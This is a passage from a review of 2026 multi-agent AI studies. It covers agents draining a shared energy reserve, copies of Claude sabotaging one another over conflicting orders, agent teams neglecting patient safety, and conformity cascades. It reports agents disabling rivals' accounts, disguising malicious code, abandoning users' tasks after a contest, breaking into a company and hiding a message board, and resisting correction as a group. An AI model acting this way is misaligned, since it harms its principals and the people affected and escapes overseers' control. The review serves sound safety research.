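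Using different models may not prevent agents from overloading a scarce resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. When there was room for well over half, a mix of models that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When room was scarcer, the mix overloaded it more often than the simplest agents did. But Johnson had set the simplest agents to seek access at exactly the rate capacity allowed, for example two-sevenths of the time if there was room for two. That amounts to rationing by lottery, so the result is better evidence for rationing than for using identical models.

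### Emptying a shared energy reserve

It is harder to tell an equilibrium from a mistake when today's use affects what is left tomorrow. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, some of whom also ran the trial of escalating fines, had four copies of one model act as households that generate electricity by day and need it at night. After using its own supply, each household is short of 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round, so together they need 11 from a shared reserve. The reserve starts with 30 kWh and holds up to 60, though heavy use wears it down. If it contains S, the next day adds

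refill = r × S × (1 − S/60)

The refill is largest, at 15r, when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied r so that the households' demand was between 80 and 120 percent of this maximum. Households could also switch off some appliances or buy from the grid.

Each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity service going. The prompt included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate. There were 180 runs of 24 rounds each, including some that tested faster refilling.

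The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, from 0 (never below it) to 1 (always empty). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated the last two columns for selfish households that discount the future by δ each round.

| Demand as a share of the largest refill | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Selfish, δ = 0.95 | Selfish, δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
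| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 120% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 120%, with more reasoning | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.58 | – | – |

In the fourth row, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied the reserve. This hurt the households themselves, as more than 93 percent of the electricity they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run. To avoid this, each household would have had to give up less than half a kilowatt-hour of its nightly 10, since the largest refill was 9.17 kWh, or 2.29 kWh per household.

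Self-interest alone doesn't explain the result, because patient selfish households would have preserved the reserve. The agents behaved more like impatient households. But the benchmark is approximate and covers only households that follow a fixed rule. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, a weak understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

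They did not test a remedy, and the right one depends on the cause. If the agents misunderstand the refill, a forecast in each prompt might be enough. If an agent correctly expects the others to take whatever it leaves, a forecast could make it hurry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that agents that hold back lose out to those that don't, so the shared system has to enforce limits. An experiment could distinguish the two causes by making one agent save while the others carry on as before. If that agent gets better service, its owner can correct the mistake alone. If it gets worse service, only a common rule will help.

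A quota would have to fall with the reserve. At 15 kWh the reserve refills by only 6.9 kWh, so four households that each kept to 2.29 kWh would still empty it. Setting the quota before a shortage would also be safer. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a simulated fishery proposed rules in code and voted on them. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when scarcity was fatal.

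### Agents with conflicting orders

Sometimes agents receive instructions that cannot all be carried out. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a machine and told each to rewrite the program on it in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each version of Claude they tested.

With every version, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human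 to step in. Greater capability also had drawbacks, since Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

An owner who wants a program rewritten is not asking for malware, so these agents were failing their own principals. Better models are therefore part of the remedy, but people could also have prevented the conflict. Whoever gave the three orders could have noticed that they clashed. If the orders come from separate owners, the machine's administrator is better placed to prevent conflict, by allowing only one agent at a time to replace the program and preventing agents from revoking each other's access. Those restrictions would work even if the models behaved badly.

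Owners may not always like the truce their agents reach. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. Training agents to settle disputes, like training them for social preferences, also risks making them better at avoiding price competition.

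### Teams that work for one owner

The owner of a whole team of agents can change any agent in it and the rules for how they interact. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on ten consulting proposals and two software projects that set business goals against ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On a seven-point ethics scale for the proposals, single agents scored 2.92 points higher, or 2.27 points higher with refusals excluded. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

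When a team's manager splits up the job, an agent that only prepares financial projections may never think about who could be hurt. Some agents did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later messages.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for ways to close the gap. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. A single agent and a team of one manager and eight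 programmers each had to find a compromise.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a team's good result on one task is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

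| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Reviewing each piece of work before accepting it | Did not close the gap |
| Reviewing it specifically for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Making every programmer responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Adding a group chat | Helped partly, with two models |
| Having the manager write a safety specification first | Helped a little, inconsistently |
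| Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with power to change any file | Worked with three of five models |
| Combining the specification and the safety lead | Worked with all five models |

The combination also did best on the news task, though it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which someone who would deal with a problem if they were alone leaves it to others when in a group. John Darley and Bibb Latané described it in 1968 among bystanders to an emergency. In a software team, eight programmers can each finish their part properly while none of them tests the whole program on real patient records. A programmer that notices the program missing patients may decide that the fault is in someone else's part.

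To measure this, another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more after accounting for these three behaviours. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

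This account can explain the failed fixes. A reviewer gives a programmer one more reason to assume that somebody else will catch the problem, and a duty that everyone shares is easy to leave to a colleague. The safety lead, by contrast, can see the whole program and has the authority to change it. The specification seems to work differently, by making each programmer more cautious. Mixing models may also help a little, since *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy falls more steeply in groups from one model family than in mixed groups.

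Competing sellers could not share such a lead without forming a cartel. A single owner could appoint one right away, but would do so only if it wanted the safety goal. In the sepsis task, the harm falls on patients, so a hospital that cared only about cost would have no reason to appoint a lead. A regulator would then have to require one, much as it would have to protect buyers from high prices.

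### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can also influence one another just by stating their opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of typically 50 agents two opinions to choose from. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents kept no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from cats or dogs to gun control, the chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

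P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. If the others are evenly divided, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of them hold the second, it chooses the first only 8 percent of the time. A group that starts with that majority settles with about 94 percent of its members supporting the second opinion, which the same group would have rejected from an even start. At this β, a group can get stuck in this way whenever the leaning, h, is weaker than about 0.27. Around 60 percent of the opinion pairs met the corresponding condition for a Gemini model and 30 percent for a ChatGPT model.

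Outsiders can exploit this. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50 and won it over, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that in some cases a number below 10 percent of the group would be enough.

In the experiment, a group counts as misaligned if it settles against its model's default opinion. But the default may be wrong, and on a question like cats or dogs, departing from it does no harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a group gets stuck than of any harm that results. Correcting a few agents in a stuck group would not change its opinion, because they would soon follow the majority again. Collecting each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers might help, much as hiding rivals' prices made pricing agents compete harder.

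The result also suggests that forums can be risky, because they show every agent what the rest are doing. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hidden message board set up by OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

### Were the agents aligned to begin with?

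Großmann uses several of these studies to argue that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, but concedes that none of them shows that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The groups may only have brought out flaws that each agent already had. Anderson raises a similar doubt about the OpenAI agents, which were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

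If so, developers could prevent much of the harm by training individual agents better, and owners would have less need to redesign their teams. Some evidence supports this. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis. But it stayed at 0.14 for news, and the later Mythos Preview had the largest sepsis gap that Srinivasan and colleagues found. GPT models showed no clear gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

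The objection doesn't cover every case. An agent that sends its job to a working server has done nothing wrong. Nine perfectly aligned agents with identical information and no way to communicate would still average at most 7.4 of the eight jobs. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that each accept human correction can still resist it as a group.

It also matters less to owners than to developers. Both studies of teams ran the same model alone and in a group, so the difference in results measures what an owner loses by using the group, even if the single agent was imperfect. An owner who cannot retrain the model can still appoint a safety lead. A developer who suspects a hidden flaw needs to test the model in teams, because an agent that neglects safety only when it has a narrow task will pass any test that gives it the whole job.
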